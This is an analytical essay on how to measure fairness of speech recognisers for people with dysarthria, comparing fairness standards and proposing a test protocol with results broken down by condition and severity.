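Most fairness studies examine whether groups have equal error rates. Researchers can express the gap between two groups' WERs as a difference, a ratio (the higher WER divided by the lower) or a share of the overall rate (the difference divided by the WER for everyone in the test). Herron and colleagues calculate the share by working out how far each group's WER is above or below the overall rate, as a percentage of that rate, and subtracting the lowest result from the highest.

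Equal relative improvement means that the error rate falls by the same percentage in every group. Under the maximin standard, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls's work on justice, the best system is the one with the lowest error rate for the worst-off group. Researchers can also apply this standard to individuals, for example by averaging the error rates of the worst-served tenth of speakers, whatever their diagnosis. Another measure is the number of people for whom a recogniser works well enough to use. Parity with human listeners means that a recogniser makes no more errors than people do on the same recordings.

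| Standard | What to calculate | Original Whisper | Five best systems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, as a difference | H − L | 0.21 points | 2.70 points | Loss |
| Equal error rates, as a ratio | H / L | 1.01 | 1.37 | Loss |
| Equal error rates, as a share of the overall rate | (H − L) / A | 0.01 | 0.26 | Loss |
| Equal relative improvement | (WER before − WER after) / WER before | – | PD 41%, ALS 56% | Not met |
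| Best result for the worst-off group | H | 17.09% | 10.06% | Progress |
| Best result for the worst-off speakers | Mean WER of the worst-served tenth | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Share of people above a usable level | People with a WER at or below a threshold / all people | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Parity with human listeners | Recogniser's WER − listeners' WER | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

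The three formulas for equal error rates agree here, but they can conflict. If two groups' error rates fall from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%, the difference halves while the ratio stays at 2. A ratio also depends on whether researchers compare errors or accuracy. Between PD and ALS, the ratio of error rates rose from 1.01 to 1.37, but the ratio of accuracies (100% minus the WER) rose only from 1.00 to 1.03.

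A standard of equal relative improvement preserves any existing inequality, because it keeps the ratio between two groups' error rates the same. In the 41-speaker test, fine-tuning removed 58% of the errors for cerebral palsy and 37% for PD. That result fails the standard, although fine-tuning helped most where error rates were highest. The standard makes more sense as a minimum, requiring the group that starts with more errors to improve at least as much as the other. The 2025 systems fail this version too, but only because PD's starting error rate was 0.21 points higher.

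The maximin verdict covers only two of the five conditions. A rough calculation from the overall error rates suggests that the error rate also fell for people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke as a group, but it could still have risen for one of these conditions.

The published averages and standard deviations imply that, across the PD and ALS groups, the person with the winning system's highest error rate had PD. Because error rates cannot fall below zero, a group with a speaker average of m and a standard deviation of s must include someone with a rate of at least m + s²/m. For the winning system's results on PD, this gives 9.61 + 14.01²/9.61, or about 30%. The highest possible rate in a group of n people is m + s√(n − 1), so nobody with ALS can have had a rate above about 28%, even if all 50 test speakers had ALS. The figures do not show whether the original Whisper had served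 the person with the highest rate better or worse.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes a family of formulas that lie between a simple average and maximin. A setting controls how much extra weight worse-off groups receive. Every setting would count the 2025 result as progress because both groups improved. The disagreement is therefore between standards that measure how well each group does and those that measure the gap between groups.

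### The argument for equal error rates

According to Lin and colleagues, speech researchers have most often treated fairness as equal performance since the mid-2010s. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Recognition errors cost people time, independence and opportunities.
2. People should get equally good service unless there is a good reason for a difference.
3. A person's diagnosis is not a good reason.
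4. The error rate shows how good the service is.

If all four are true, error rates should be the same for every diagnosis.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which voice assistants failed people who stutter, and others in which dictated medical notes contained wrong drug names and doses.

The fourth premise is weaker. The original Whisper had almost the same WER for PD and ALS but preserved less of the meaning for ALS. Some failures also happen before recognition starts. Many devices treat a pause as the end of a request, so they cut off people who pause mid-sentence, even when the recogniser would have transcribed every word correctly.

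The best-known objection, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection, is to the second premise. Suppose a developer deliberately adds errors to the transcripts of people with ALS until their WER rises from 7.36% to 10.06%. The gap disappears and all three formulas give a perfect result, but nobody is better off.

A measure of the gap between groups can favour a recogniser that performs badly for everyone. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of Whisper on Dutch before and after fine-tuning it on about 430 hours of speech from native adults. They compared the results for native adults on the telephone with those for five other groups talking to a machine: children, teenagers, older adults, non-native teenagers and non-native adults.

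| | Native adults | Average of the five other groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.1% | 55.7% | 1.6 points |
| After fine-tuning | 22.7% | 48.6% | 25.9 points |

By this measure, fine-tuning made the recogniser about 16 times as unfair, although error rates fell for four of the five groups and rose by only 0.3 points for the fifth. The untuned version appeared nearly fair because it got more than half the words wrong for almost everyone. Averaging the gaps also hid large differences. Before fine-tuning, the WER was 40.6% for teenagers, which was below the native adults' rate, and 73.1% for non-native adults, which was above it, so the two gaps largely cancelled out.

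### Replies to the levelling-down objection

Supporters of equality can reply that equality is one aim among several. Adding errors for people with ALS would make the results more equal but worse overall, and a sensible developer would reject the change. Lin and colleagues similarly write that a narrow gap does not imply fairness if performance remains poor for every group. This reply answers the objection, but developers then need to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap.

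Alternatively, developers could reject any change that makes a group worse off and use equality only to choose among the remaining options. This rule would matter in practice, because Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) found in a study of Dutch speech that companies' updates to their recognisers do not always improve accuracy or reduce differences between groups. But a strict version would have blocked the fine-tuned Dutch Whisper because its error rate rose by 0.3 points for non-native teenagers, even though it fell by almost 15 points for non-native adults. The rule needs to tolerate small changes, which may be due to chance.

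Others give up equality but keep the concern for people who fare badly. Maximin, for example, judges a system by its error rate for the worst-off group. Adding errors for people with ALS is then no improvement, because the rate for people with PD stays the same. However, maximin gives no weight to errors outside the worst-off group. It ranks a system with a WER of 10.05% for PD and 10.04% for ALS above the average of the five best systems, with 10.06% and 7.36%. People with ALS would get over a third more errors, while the benefit to people with PD would be too small to notice.

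A gap in error rates between groups can do harm when people compete. Lin and colleagues cite a study of automatically scored job interviews in which commercial recognisers were less accurate for people speaking a second language. If a recogniser improves for all candidates but less for one group, that group may become less likely to get the job. Equal error rates matter most in cases like this. When someone dictates a message or turns on a lamp, another person's lower error rate does not harm them, so it is hard to see an improvement for both groups as a loss, even if the gap widens.

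The wider gap between PD and ALS is therefore a reason to investigate why recognition improved less for PD, but not to go back to the original Whisper.

### Is some speech simply harder?

A developer might defend the remaining gap by saying that some speech is harder to recognise. This argument also has several premises:

1. Dysarthria removes or blurs some of the differences between words.
2. No recogniser can fully recover the lost information, so each group has a minimum error rate, and some groups' minimums are higher than others'.
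3. Developers are not to blame for errors that nobody could avoid.

On this view, a gap is unfair only where it is larger than the gap between the minimums.

The first premise is clearly true, because when weak muscles turn "toe" into "no", the sound alone no longer identifies the word. The second is plausible, but nobody knows the minimum error rates. Fine-tuning removed roughly half of the original Whisper's errors for PD and ALS, so much of the error was avoidable. The nearly equal starting error rates therefore could not have shown which group's speech was harder to recognize.

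Human listeners' accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much information the speech still contains. *Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease* (Moya-Galé, Walsh and Goudarzi, 2022) compared Google's recogniser with 30 listeners who had no experience of speech disorders. Twenty people with Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people read sentences of five to nine words, and an app added the babble of ten other voices. The recogniser was counted as successful on a sentence if its share of correct words matched or exceeded the average of three listeners.

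The estimated probability of success was 0.78 for speakers with PD and 0.82 for healthy speakers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probability fell by about 0.03 with each extra word in the sentence. Ties counted as successes, so sentences that were easy for both the listeners and the recogniser raised the figures. All the speakers with PD had mild or moderate dysarthria.

The recogniser matched listeners on most sentences, but its median accuracy differed more between healthy speakers and speakers with PD than the listeners' did. At least some of its difficulty with PD speech therefore seems to have come from the recogniser itself rather than from information lost in the speech.

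*Dysarthric Speech Intelligibility Evaluation* (Dam, Berta and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 listeners with four speech recognisers on Hungarian speech from 15 people with dysarthria and five healthy people. Nineteen of the listeners had trained in speech and language therapy. The table gives intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Severity | Speakers | Recognisers | Trained listeners | Untrained listeners |
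|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mild | 7 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Severe | 3 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The recognisers were furthest behind listeners for mild dysarthria and slightly ahead of them for severe dysarthria. If a company aimed only for parity with listeners, it would work on mild dysarthria and leave the most severely affected speakers with a recogniser that hardly works. The comparison is loose, though, because the listeners rated the speech's intelligibility on a sliding scale, while the recognisers were scored on their errors. Someone can rate speech as fairly clear without being able to transcribe every word.

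Recognisers can make fewer errors than human listeners on severely dysarthric speech. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), both the listeners and three recognisers without fine-tuning had an average WER above 70% on one person's speech. Recognisers fine-tuned on that person's recordings still had a WER above 23%, but they did better than the listeners, so the speech contained much more usable information than the listeners had extracted.

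The result of a comparison also depends on who is listening. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* describes a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent breathing opening in the neck. The researchers used 25 recordings of one to three words each to test a recogniser trained on the teenager's voice.

| Listener or system | CER |
|---|---|
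| Eight people who did not know the speaker | 118% |
| Four of the speaker's assistants | 71% |
| Personal recogniser | 57% |
| Best of the four assistants | 42% |

The recogniser meets the standard when compared with strangers or the average assistant, but not when compared with the best assistant. That assistant had helped to prepare the recordings and had practised understanding the speaker from sound alone. The other assistants usually rely on lip-reading, gestures and asking the speaker to repeat things, so their results understate how well they understand the speaker in person.

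The listeners that a speech recognition system is compared with should depend on what the system is for. Strangers are a reasonable comparison for a telephone service, while captions for friends and carers would need to improve on what those people already understand.

The third premise, that developers are not to blame for unavoidable errors, may be true, but someone whose speech no recogniser can handle still has to reach the bank or control the heating. If the errors are unavoidable, the company has a reason to offer another way to do these things, such as typing or a human operator.

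### How much accuracy is enough

A company can ask how many people can use its product, rather than comparing people with one another. It sets a maximum acceptable WER and counts the people in each group who are at or below it. Lin and colleagues suggest using such a threshold to apply fairness tests designed for yes-or-no decisions to speech recognition. This standard avoids levelling down, since making a recogniser worse never brings anyone's WER down to the threshold.

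The difficulty is choosing the threshold. Google's Relate app rates a personal recogniser's accuracy as high if its expected WER is under 15%, medium from 15% to 35%, and low above that. These ratings give users an idea of what to expect, but they are not based on the accuracy needed for any particular task. Nobody appears to have published tested thresholds for tasks such as dictating a message, following captions or controlling a device.

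Relate calculates an expected WER from a set of general phrases. Cave compared this expected WER with the results from conversations by his three participants with ALS. Two speech therapists also judged whether each caption had kept the meaning. The table shows his results averaged over each person's sessions.

| Person | Relate's forecast (WER) | WER in conversation | Captions that kept the meaning |
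|---|---|---|---|
| Pam | 15–35% | 44% | 43% |
| Bob | 15–35% | 40% | 36% |
| Elsbeth | Under 15% | 33% | 25% |

All three had a higher error rate in conversation than Relate had forecast. At a threshold of 35%, only Elsbeth would count as having a usable recogniser, yet her captions kept the meaning least often. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that using a WER threshold can lead to the wrong person being counted as having a usable recogniser.

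All three found the captions useful only in some situations. Pam preferred a whiteboard when talking to her doctor, and Bob typed on his phone when his exact words mattered. Elsbeth said Relate was "not for serious conversations", and she decided not to use it in meetings with her university supervisor because she worried about how the supervisor would react to the errors. By contrast, the users Tobin and colleagues describe found error rates of roughly 15–20% good enough for everyday tasks.

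Training a recogniser on a few important words can also make a large difference to how often phrases keep their meaning. After her fifth session, Pam recorded 50 names and other proper nouns to train her recogniser. Among phrases containing these words, the share that lost their meaning then fell from 70% to 24%. Her average WER hardly changed, falling from about 45% in the first five sessions to 44% in the last five.

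What people will accept also depends on their alternatives. The Czech teenager found the personal recogniser useful even though it got more than half the characters wrong on short phrases. Its delay of about 2.5 seconds was acceptable because human listeners usually took longer to work out what the teenager had said. Pam, Bob and Elsbeth were talking to people who already understood much of their speech, so captions helped them less, even with a lower error rate.

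Any single threshold also hides changes that do not cross it. With a 35% threshold, a person whose WER falls from 36% to 34% counts as a success, but one whose WER falls from 90% to 40% does not, although the second person has gained far more. A developer who wants a better score therefore has a reason to focus on people just above the threshold and neglect those with the most severe dysarthria.

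### Combining accuracy and fairness in one score

A combined score is meant to reward accuracy and equality together, so that a recogniser cannot win by being equally bad for everyone. Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, propose the Fairness-Adjusted ASR Score (FAAS) for a public ranking of recognisers. They test each system on a tenth of the Fair-speech recordings and calculate the score in six steps:

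1. Use a mixed-effects Poisson regression to predict a WER for each group, such as each age band.
2. Give the group with the lowest predicted WER a score of 100 and the group with the highest a score of 0. Place the others in between in proportion.
3. Average the scores for each characteristic, such as age, giving larger groups more weight.
4. Test whether the groups differ significantly. If the p-value is below 0.05, multiply the average by p / 0.05.
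5. Average the results for all characteristics to get an overall fairness score, F.
6. Calculate FAAS = 10 × log₁₀(F / WER), with the WER written as a fraction.

The published ranking shows why the score has to include accuracy. The smallest version of Whisper had a higher fairness score than the medium version (64.78 against 56.57), although its WER was also higher (24% against 6%). The medium version still ranked above it on FAAS (29.41 against 24.25).

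The formula contains a value judgement that users of the ranking may not notice. Doubling the fairness score adds 3 points to FAAS, and so does halving the WER. Because of this weighting, a version of the recogniser Wav2Vec2 ranked above another recogniser, HuBERT, despite a higher WER (43% against 40%). Someone who cares more about accuracy could reasonably reverse that order. Lin and colleagues advise researchers who use combined scores to be open about such choices.

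The second step also discards the size of the gaps. Groups with error rates of 5%, 6% and 7% get scores of 100, 50 and 0, and so do groups with rates of 5%, 30% and 55%. The significance test restores some of this information, but its p-value depends on the number of speakers as well as the size of the gap. If a larger test measures the same gap more precisely, the p-value falls, and so does the recogniser's fairness score.

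The PD and ALS results show how much the significance test can affect FAAS. With only these two groups, ALS scores 100 and PD scores 0 both before and after fine-tuning, so the fairness score is the same whether the gap is 0.21 or 2.70 points. If neither gap is significant, FAAS rises by 2.4 points because the overall WER fell. If a larger test found the same error rates but a p-value of 0.01 for the wider gap, a 7-point penalty would make FAAS fall by 4.6 points instead. FAAS would differ between the two tests only because the larger one had more speakers, not because the recogniser performed any worse.

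## Designing a test that shows who is served

Nobody can apply several of these standards to the 2025 results, because the organisers did not publish each speaker's error rate or measure how well human listeners understood the same recordings. Researchers who want to show whom a recogniser serves have to plan for that before they start recording.

### The mix of conditions

Choosing test speakers at random carries any imbalance in the collection into the test. Zheng and colleagues chose speakers for the 2025 test this way, and people with Parkinson's disease supplied 75.9% of its speech.

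The Speech Accessibility Project calls the corpus for its second challenge, SAPC2, "etiology-balanced". But only 13 of the 193 people in the hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease, according to counts Nguyen and colleagues took from the organisers' website. It would be best to confirm these counts with the organisers before planning an analysis around them. The counts combine both hidden sets, so the mix in either one could differ.

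The mix alone can change a recogniser's score. The fine-tuned Parakeet had a CER of 6.09% on the 41 speakers whom Nguyen and colleagues set aside. Weighting its error rates for ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke and PD (in that order) by the number of hidden-test speakers gives:

(66 × 4.95% + 58 × 8.49% + 32 × 7.00% + 24 × 8.56% + 13 × 4.76%) / 193 = 6.79%

If PD made up 76% of the test, as in 2025, and the other four conditions 6% each, the same error rates would give an overall rate of 5.36%. The table shows the same calculation for Parakeet before fine-tuning.

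| Weights for the five conditions | CER before fine-tuning | CER after fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD 76%, the others 6% each | 9.57% | 5.36% | 44% |
| By number of speakers among the 41 | 13.11% | 6.38% | 51% |
| Equal | 14.36% | 6.75% | 53% |
| By number of speakers in the SAPC2 hidden sets | 14.57% | 6.79% | 53% |

Even the measured benefit of fine-tuning depends on who takes the test. The second row also shows that about 0.3 points of the rise from 6.09% to 6.79% come from weighting speakers equally rather than from the new mix of speakers, since the published 6.09% probably gives more weight to people who recorded more text.

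The mix of disorders changes the overall error rate more in a larger group of speakers. dys-asr tested its SAPC2 recogniser on 124 new speakers and found average word error rates (WER) of 7.49% for Parkinson's disease (PD), 9.42% for ALS, 14.80% for stroke, 20.38% for cerebral palsy and 21.64% for Down syndrome. At these rates, the overall WER would be 9.7% with the 2025 share of PD speakers and 15.3% with the SAPC2 mix.

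The headline scores of the two challenges are therefore not comparable. A system that matches the 2025 winner's WER of about 8% on a test like the 2025 one could still score well above 10% on SAPC2.

The mix of conditions in a test can also determine which system scores better. Nguyen and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet on the 41 speakers without fine-tuning. Whisper had the lower CER for cerebral palsy (19.59% against 20.37%), but Parakeet had the lower CER for each of the other four conditions. If those four were weighted equally, Whisper would have the lower overall CER only if speakers with cerebral palsy made up more than about 56% of the test.

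The right mix depends on the test's purpose. Equal weights suit a challenge meant to encourage progress on all five conditions. A company may prefer population weights, which match the mix of people likely to use its product. Stroke is much more common than ALS, for example, so it might get much more weight. But population weights can hide a failure in a small group. If people with ALS made up 2% of users and their CER doubled from 4.95% to 9.90%, the overall CER would rise by about 0.1 percentage points with population weights, compared with about 1 point with equal weights.

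Researchers can test similar numbers of people with each condition and publish the results separately, so that readers can weight the conditions themselves rather than accept one mix for everyone. Recruiting in proportion to the population would leave too few people with the rarer conditions to measure their error rates.

### Severity and missing speakers

A random sample also tends to include few people with severe dysarthria. Clinicians gave most of the 2025 challenge recordings the mildest intelligibility rating, as *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* shows. If 10% of people with a condition have severe dysarthria, random samples of 80 will include eight of them on average, but about one sample in six will include five or fewer.

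Sampling by condition and severity together prevents this. Researchers set a target for each combination, such as 25 people with severe dysarthria after a stroke, and recruit until they reach it. They can later weight the severity bands to match any population.

Clinicians must rate the speakers before researchers can sort them this way. The Speech Accessibility Project's ratings do not yet cover everyone, and the rated recordings in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* included no stroke speakers. According to the project's *FAQ on using our data*, 15 recordings per participant will eventually have ratings.

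An overall severity rating seems reliable enough for this purpose. Tobin, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals With Disordered Speech*, had two speech-language pathologists rate the same 64 recordings on a five-level scale. Their overall severity ratings differed by at most one level for 98.4% of the recordings, compared with only 57.8% for their ratings of speech consistency.

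Some people are left out of tests because their speech is too severely affected or changes too fast. Tobin and colleagues excluded anyone whose speech had clearly declined over the days and weeks of recording, because the original severity rating would no longer have been accurate. That was reasonable for their study, but it removes people with fast-progressing ALS, who may have the most trouble keeping a recogniser working.

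Shorter sessions would let more of these people take part. SAP asks for hundreds of recordings, which are valuable for training, but a test needs far fewer. With the standard deviations assumed earlier (14 points between people and 25 points between one person's recordings), the average for 75 people has a standard error of 1.62 points with 400 recordings each and 1.70 points with 30 each.

Researchers should also count the people who still cannot take part. Suppose 80 of 100 eligible people make recordings and have an average WER of 15%. If the recogniser got every word wrong for the other 20, the average for all 100 would be 32%. The true figure is probably between the two, but readers can't judge how far off the published 15% might be unless they know that 20 people are missing.

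### New speakers and new sentences

A recogniser has an advantage with speakers whose recordings it was trained on, so both SAP challenges keep test speakers out of the training data. This separation is harder to guarantee outside a challenge. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project* reports that about 65 organisations use the project's data, which now includes about 1,130 participants. A researcher who builds a test from this release may unknowingly include speakers whose recordings one of the recognisers was trained on.

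Even careful teams make the mistake of including the same speakers in both training and test data. Muller and colleagues check their collection for this automatically, and the check once found dozens of such speakers.

Repeated sentences may cause a larger error than repeated speakers. To compare the two, Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of Parakeet on recordings from 300 speakers, holding some back. They then tested it on the held-back recordings and on 124 new speakers. The table shows the character error rate (CER).

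| | Sentence seen in training | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker heard in training | 1.45% | 5.02% |
| New speaker | 2.58% | 6.42% |

The error rate rose by nearly four points on new sentences, but by less than one and a half on new speakers. Before fine-tuning, Parakeet had done worse on the familiar sentences than on the new ones, so the familiar sentences were not inherently easier.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on a sentence, because the groups also differed in speakers, type of prompt and length. Among recordings of similar length, the character error rate was 4.89% for familiar sentences and 8.32% for new ones, which lowers the ratio of new to familiar from about 2.5 to 1.7. The benefit of a familiar speaker may also be overstated, because those test recordings came from the same sessions as the training recordings.

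Test results on familiar sentences may be most misleading for people with severe dysarthria. For the 30 training speakers with the highest error rates, the CER was 5.84% on held-back recordings of sentences they had said in training and 29.03% on new sentences. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this contrast is exaggerated because they chose the 30 speakers by the same model's errors. Still, a test of familiar commands could make a recogniser seem to work well for someone who could not use it to write a message.

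Removing sentences that also occurred in training cut the second hidden test set of 2025 from 17,752 recordings to 8,043. The organisers do not mention a similar step in their description of SAPC2. In the SAPC2 development data, 78% of the recordings are of sentences used to train Nguyen and colleagues' model, so the model's score on the full set mostly measures its accuracy on sentences it was trained on.

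Removing every familiar sentence from the test is not always right, however. People often repeat commands such as "turn on the lights" to their devices, and a recogniser that has learned common commands is more useful to them. Researchers can report results for familiar and new sentences separately. If a company keeps its training data secret, researchers can write new sentences for the test.

### Reading aloud and conversation

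Most test recordings contain read speech, but few people read from a script when they use a recogniser. Tobin and colleagues compared reading with conversation in 27 people from Google's Project Euphonia. The group included eleven people with ALS, five with cerebral palsy, one with Down syndrome and one who had had a stroke, but nobody with Parkinson's disease. Each person read phrases from a screen, then talked with someone they knew or answered an interviewer's open questions.

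The researchers tested a general Google recogniser and a personal one for each participant, and no test phrase appeared in the personal training data. Across both kinds of recogniser, the median WER was 14.6% for reading and 36.1% for conversation. The personal recognisers made far fewer errors than the general one, but they still made more in conversation than in reading. For conversation by people with severe speech impairments, the median WER fell from 90% with the general recogniser to 28% with the personal ones.

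Longer sentences and more varied words appeared to be the main reasons recognition was less accurate for conversation than for read speech. Pathologists also judged articulation to be worse in conversation, although overall severity was about the same. Background noise does not explain the gap, because the read recordings were slightly noisier.

Training on the kind of speech being tested helped. Eight of the participants had enough recordings to train personal recognisers on reading alone, conversation alone or an equal mixture. The mixture worked about as well on conversation as training on conversation alone, and about as well on reading as training on reading alone. A test that contained only reading would not have shown the benefit of including conversation in the training.

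Researchers should report separate results for SAP's commands, sentences from novels and answers to questions, partly because how much each affects an overall score depends on how they average. In the SAPC2 training data, for example, recordings with square-bracketed text in their transcripts made up 12% of the recordings but 31% of the audio. The brackets mark interview questions and removed personal details. Separate results would also make it clearer when one group's test contained easier material, as the Down syndrome group's did.

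Transcripts of unscripted speech need extra checking because researchers have no script to compare them with. Errors in these reference transcripts can make a faulty recogniser look more accurate than it is. The early version of dys-asr that added unspoken interview questions to its transcripts had a WER of 13.46% on references containing the same questions, but 22.29% on corrected references.

### Recording conditions

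Recordings made at home on people's own devices are closer to everyday use than studio recordings, but devices and rooms may differ between diagnoses. If people with cerebral palsy more often use a tablet mounted on a wheelchair, and people with PD more often hold a phone close to the mouth, part of the gap in accuracy between the two groups could be due to the microphone and its position.

Herron and colleagues advise researchers to keep recording quality similar across groups when comparing voices. They also note that noise and old equipment are part of real use, and that some groups encounter them more often. A test of everyday service should therefore keep these differences, but researchers need to record them to explain any gap in accuracy between groups. One way to do this is to have some participants say the same phrases on both their own device and a standard phone.

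The usual measure of recording quality, the ratio of speech to background noise, depends on how loudly a person speaks as well as on the room. Two people in equally quiet rooms will have different ratios if one has the soft voice typical of PD. Adjusting for the ratio would then remove part of the effect of PD itself. The loudness of the background during pauses is a better measure of room noise.

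SAP excludes recordings without speech and those in which the equipment distorts the voice enough to make it significantly harder to understand. This makes sense for training data. But someone who cannot hold a phone steady may regularly produce distorted recordings, so researchers testing everyday use should report how many recordings they removed for each condition.

Software can also skip recordings without anyone noticing. Muller and colleagues found that their test program had skipped the real dysarthric speech in eight languages because it could not open the files, but had still produced error rates from the wrong recordings. Comparing the number of recordings scored with the number in the test would reveal the problem.

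### Languages

All five conditions can currently be compared only in English. The table shows the number of speakers with each condition in the inventory by Muller and colleagues, for the eight languages with the most speakers across all five.

| Language | PD | ALS | Cerebral palsy | Down syndrome | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 445 | 321 | 286 | 165 | 102 |
| Italian | 28 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
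| Spanish | 106 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slovak | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandarin | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Akan | 0 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamil | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Italian is the only language besides English with at least ten speakers for each of two conditions. But the 81 Italian speakers with ALS recorded only long vowels and repeated syllables, which contain no words for a recogniser to transcribe. So no language other than English has enough speech for even a small comparison of two conditions.

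Combining languages would not help. If researchers compared Slovak speakers with PD to Mandarin speakers with cerebral palsy, they could not separate the effect of the condition from that of the language.

Even large multilingual studies can have results that depend on SAP. In Muller and colleagues' analysis of consonants, condition accounted for about 15% of the variation in how well speakers separated nasal from oral sounds. Without SAP, the figure was 1%, mainly because only 14 speakers with ALS remained.

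Reports should therefore label English results as English. SAP's speakers come from the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, so the results may not apply even to English speakers elsewhere. For other languages, the most useful first step would be to record people with a second condition where one is already well covered, such as Mandarin speakers with PD or Spanish speakers with cerebral palsy.

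### What to publish

A hidden test stops teams from tuning their systems to the answers, but it also hides who is served if teams receive only an overall score, as in SAPC2. The organisers could score each condition separately on their own server without releasing any recordings. If they published these scores only once, after the competition closed, teams could not use repeated entries to tune a system to a few speakers.

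A single average also shows little about how well a recogniser works for each person. On the 124 new speakers, dys-asr's recogniser had a WER of 11.51% over all words and 13.84% averaged over speakers. Individual rates ranged from 1.24% to 71.50%, with 65 people below 10% and 12 above 30%.

Detailed results can threaten privacy when groups are very small. If someone knows that a colleague was the only test participant with severe dysarthria after a stroke, they can learn the colleague's individual result from the error rate published for that group.

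Leaving that result out of the table may not hide it. If ten people have an average error rate of 20% and nine of them average 15%, the tenth person's rate must be 65% (10 × 20 − 9 × 15).

The recordings carry a greater risk of identifying participants. Muller and colleagues used software to match the voices of three people, each the only participant in a collection. When the software searched among about 2,300 speakers, most of its matches were wrong for two of the three, but nearly all were right when the search covered only one person. Naming the country, condition and institution can narrow the search that much, so Muller and colleagues publish only the language and type of condition for such people.

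Averages over larger groups are much more reliable, so if a group is too small, researchers can merge neighbouring severity bands within a condition. Herron and colleagues suggest putting small groups in an "other" category, but this would hide conditions that a disability test should report. In the inventory, 119 of the 132 Dutch speakers are in a mixed or other category, so researchers cannot use their speech to compare the five conditions.

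SAP publishes age, gender, race and region only as totals, which protects participants but prevents outside researchers from checking whether a factor such as accent explains a gap between conditions. SAP could run these checks itself and publish the results. If a participant withdraws, users must delete that person's recordings when SAP asks. A test built on SAP can therefore change over time, so researchers should state which version they used and run both recognisers on it.

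### A protocol for comparing two recognisers

The following plan compares recognisers A and B for people with the five conditions.

1. **Set the main comparison.** Before recording, the researchers choose the difference in WER between A and B for each condition as the main result. With five comparisons, each must meet a 1% threshold instead of the usual 5%.
2. **Recruit 375 new speakers.** They find 25 people for each combination of the five conditions and three severity bands. Two clinicians rate everyone on the same scale without seeing any recogniser's output. The researchers also count the people who wanted to take part but could not.
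3. **Record 30 items per person.** Everyone reads the same ten commands and ten simple sentences, all newly written, and answers ten open questions. They use their own devices and record on two different days.
4. **Run both recognisers on every recording.** The researchers count a missing output as a complete failure and check that no recording has disappeared. A second transcriber checks the references.
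5. **Average over people.** The researchers calculate each person's WER, then the average for each severity band, then the average of the three bands. They also report CER, SemScore, the median, and separate results for reading and conversation.
6. **Calculate speaker intervals.** They resample whole speakers within each combination of condition and severity, keeping each person's results for A and B together.
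7. **Publish results by condition and by severity.** They add the number of people with high error rates and the number missing from the test.

The precision depends on how much speakers vary. Suppose the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 3 points among people with mild dysarthria, 6 points for moderate and 15 for severe. For one condition, the standard error of the average difference is:

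√((3² + 6² + 15²) / 25) / 3 = 1.1 points

The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points between the recognisers at the 1% threshold. Comparing two conditions is less precise because each condition involves different people. If error rates have standard deviations of 4, 9 and 20 points in the three bands, the test could detect a gap of about 5.9 points between conditions at the 5% threshold.

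Finding 75 new people with stroke will be difficult because the inventory lists only 97 in all of SAP. With 24 people, eight in each band, the 99% interval for the difference between A and B would be about ±5.0 points instead of ±2.8. Publishing that wider interval is still better than leaving stroke out.

The table uses invented figures to show how the main results might look. The 99% interval for each condition's WER is about ±3.8 points.

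| Condition (75 people each) | WER, A | WER, B | B minus A (99% interval) | People above 30%, A | People above 30%, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 18.0% | 17.0% | −1.0 (−3.8 to 1.8) | 17 | 14 |
| ALS | 21.0% | 19.0% | −2.0 (−4.8 to 0.8) | 20 | 16 |
| Cerebral palsy | 28.0% | 24.0% | −4.0 (−6.8 to −1.2) | 26 | 22 |
| Down syndrome | 25.0% | 23.7% | −1.3 (−4.2 to 1.5) | 23 | 20 |
| Stroke | 23.0% | 20.7% | −2.3 (−5.2 to 0.5) | 22 | 18 |
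| All, equal weights | 23.0% | 20.9% | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.9) | 108 | 90 |

B is better for people with cerebral palsy and on average over all five conditions. For each of the other four conditions, the interval includes zero, so the test does not show which recogniser is better. Grouping the same 375 people by severity gives different results.

| Severity (125 people each) | WER, A | WER, B | B minus A (99% interval) |
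|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6.0% | 7.6% | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.3) |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 0.0 (−1.4 to 1.4) |
| Severe | 46.6% | 38.6% | −8.0 (−11.5 to −4.5) |

B gets fewer words wrong for people with severe dysarthria but more wrong for people with mild dysarthria. In a random sample with 80% mild, 15% moderate and 5% severe speakers, A would have a WER of 9.6% and B 10.5%. A challenge that published only this overall score would name A the winner, and a company that chose A as a result would give people with severe dysarthria the recogniser that gets more of their words wrong.
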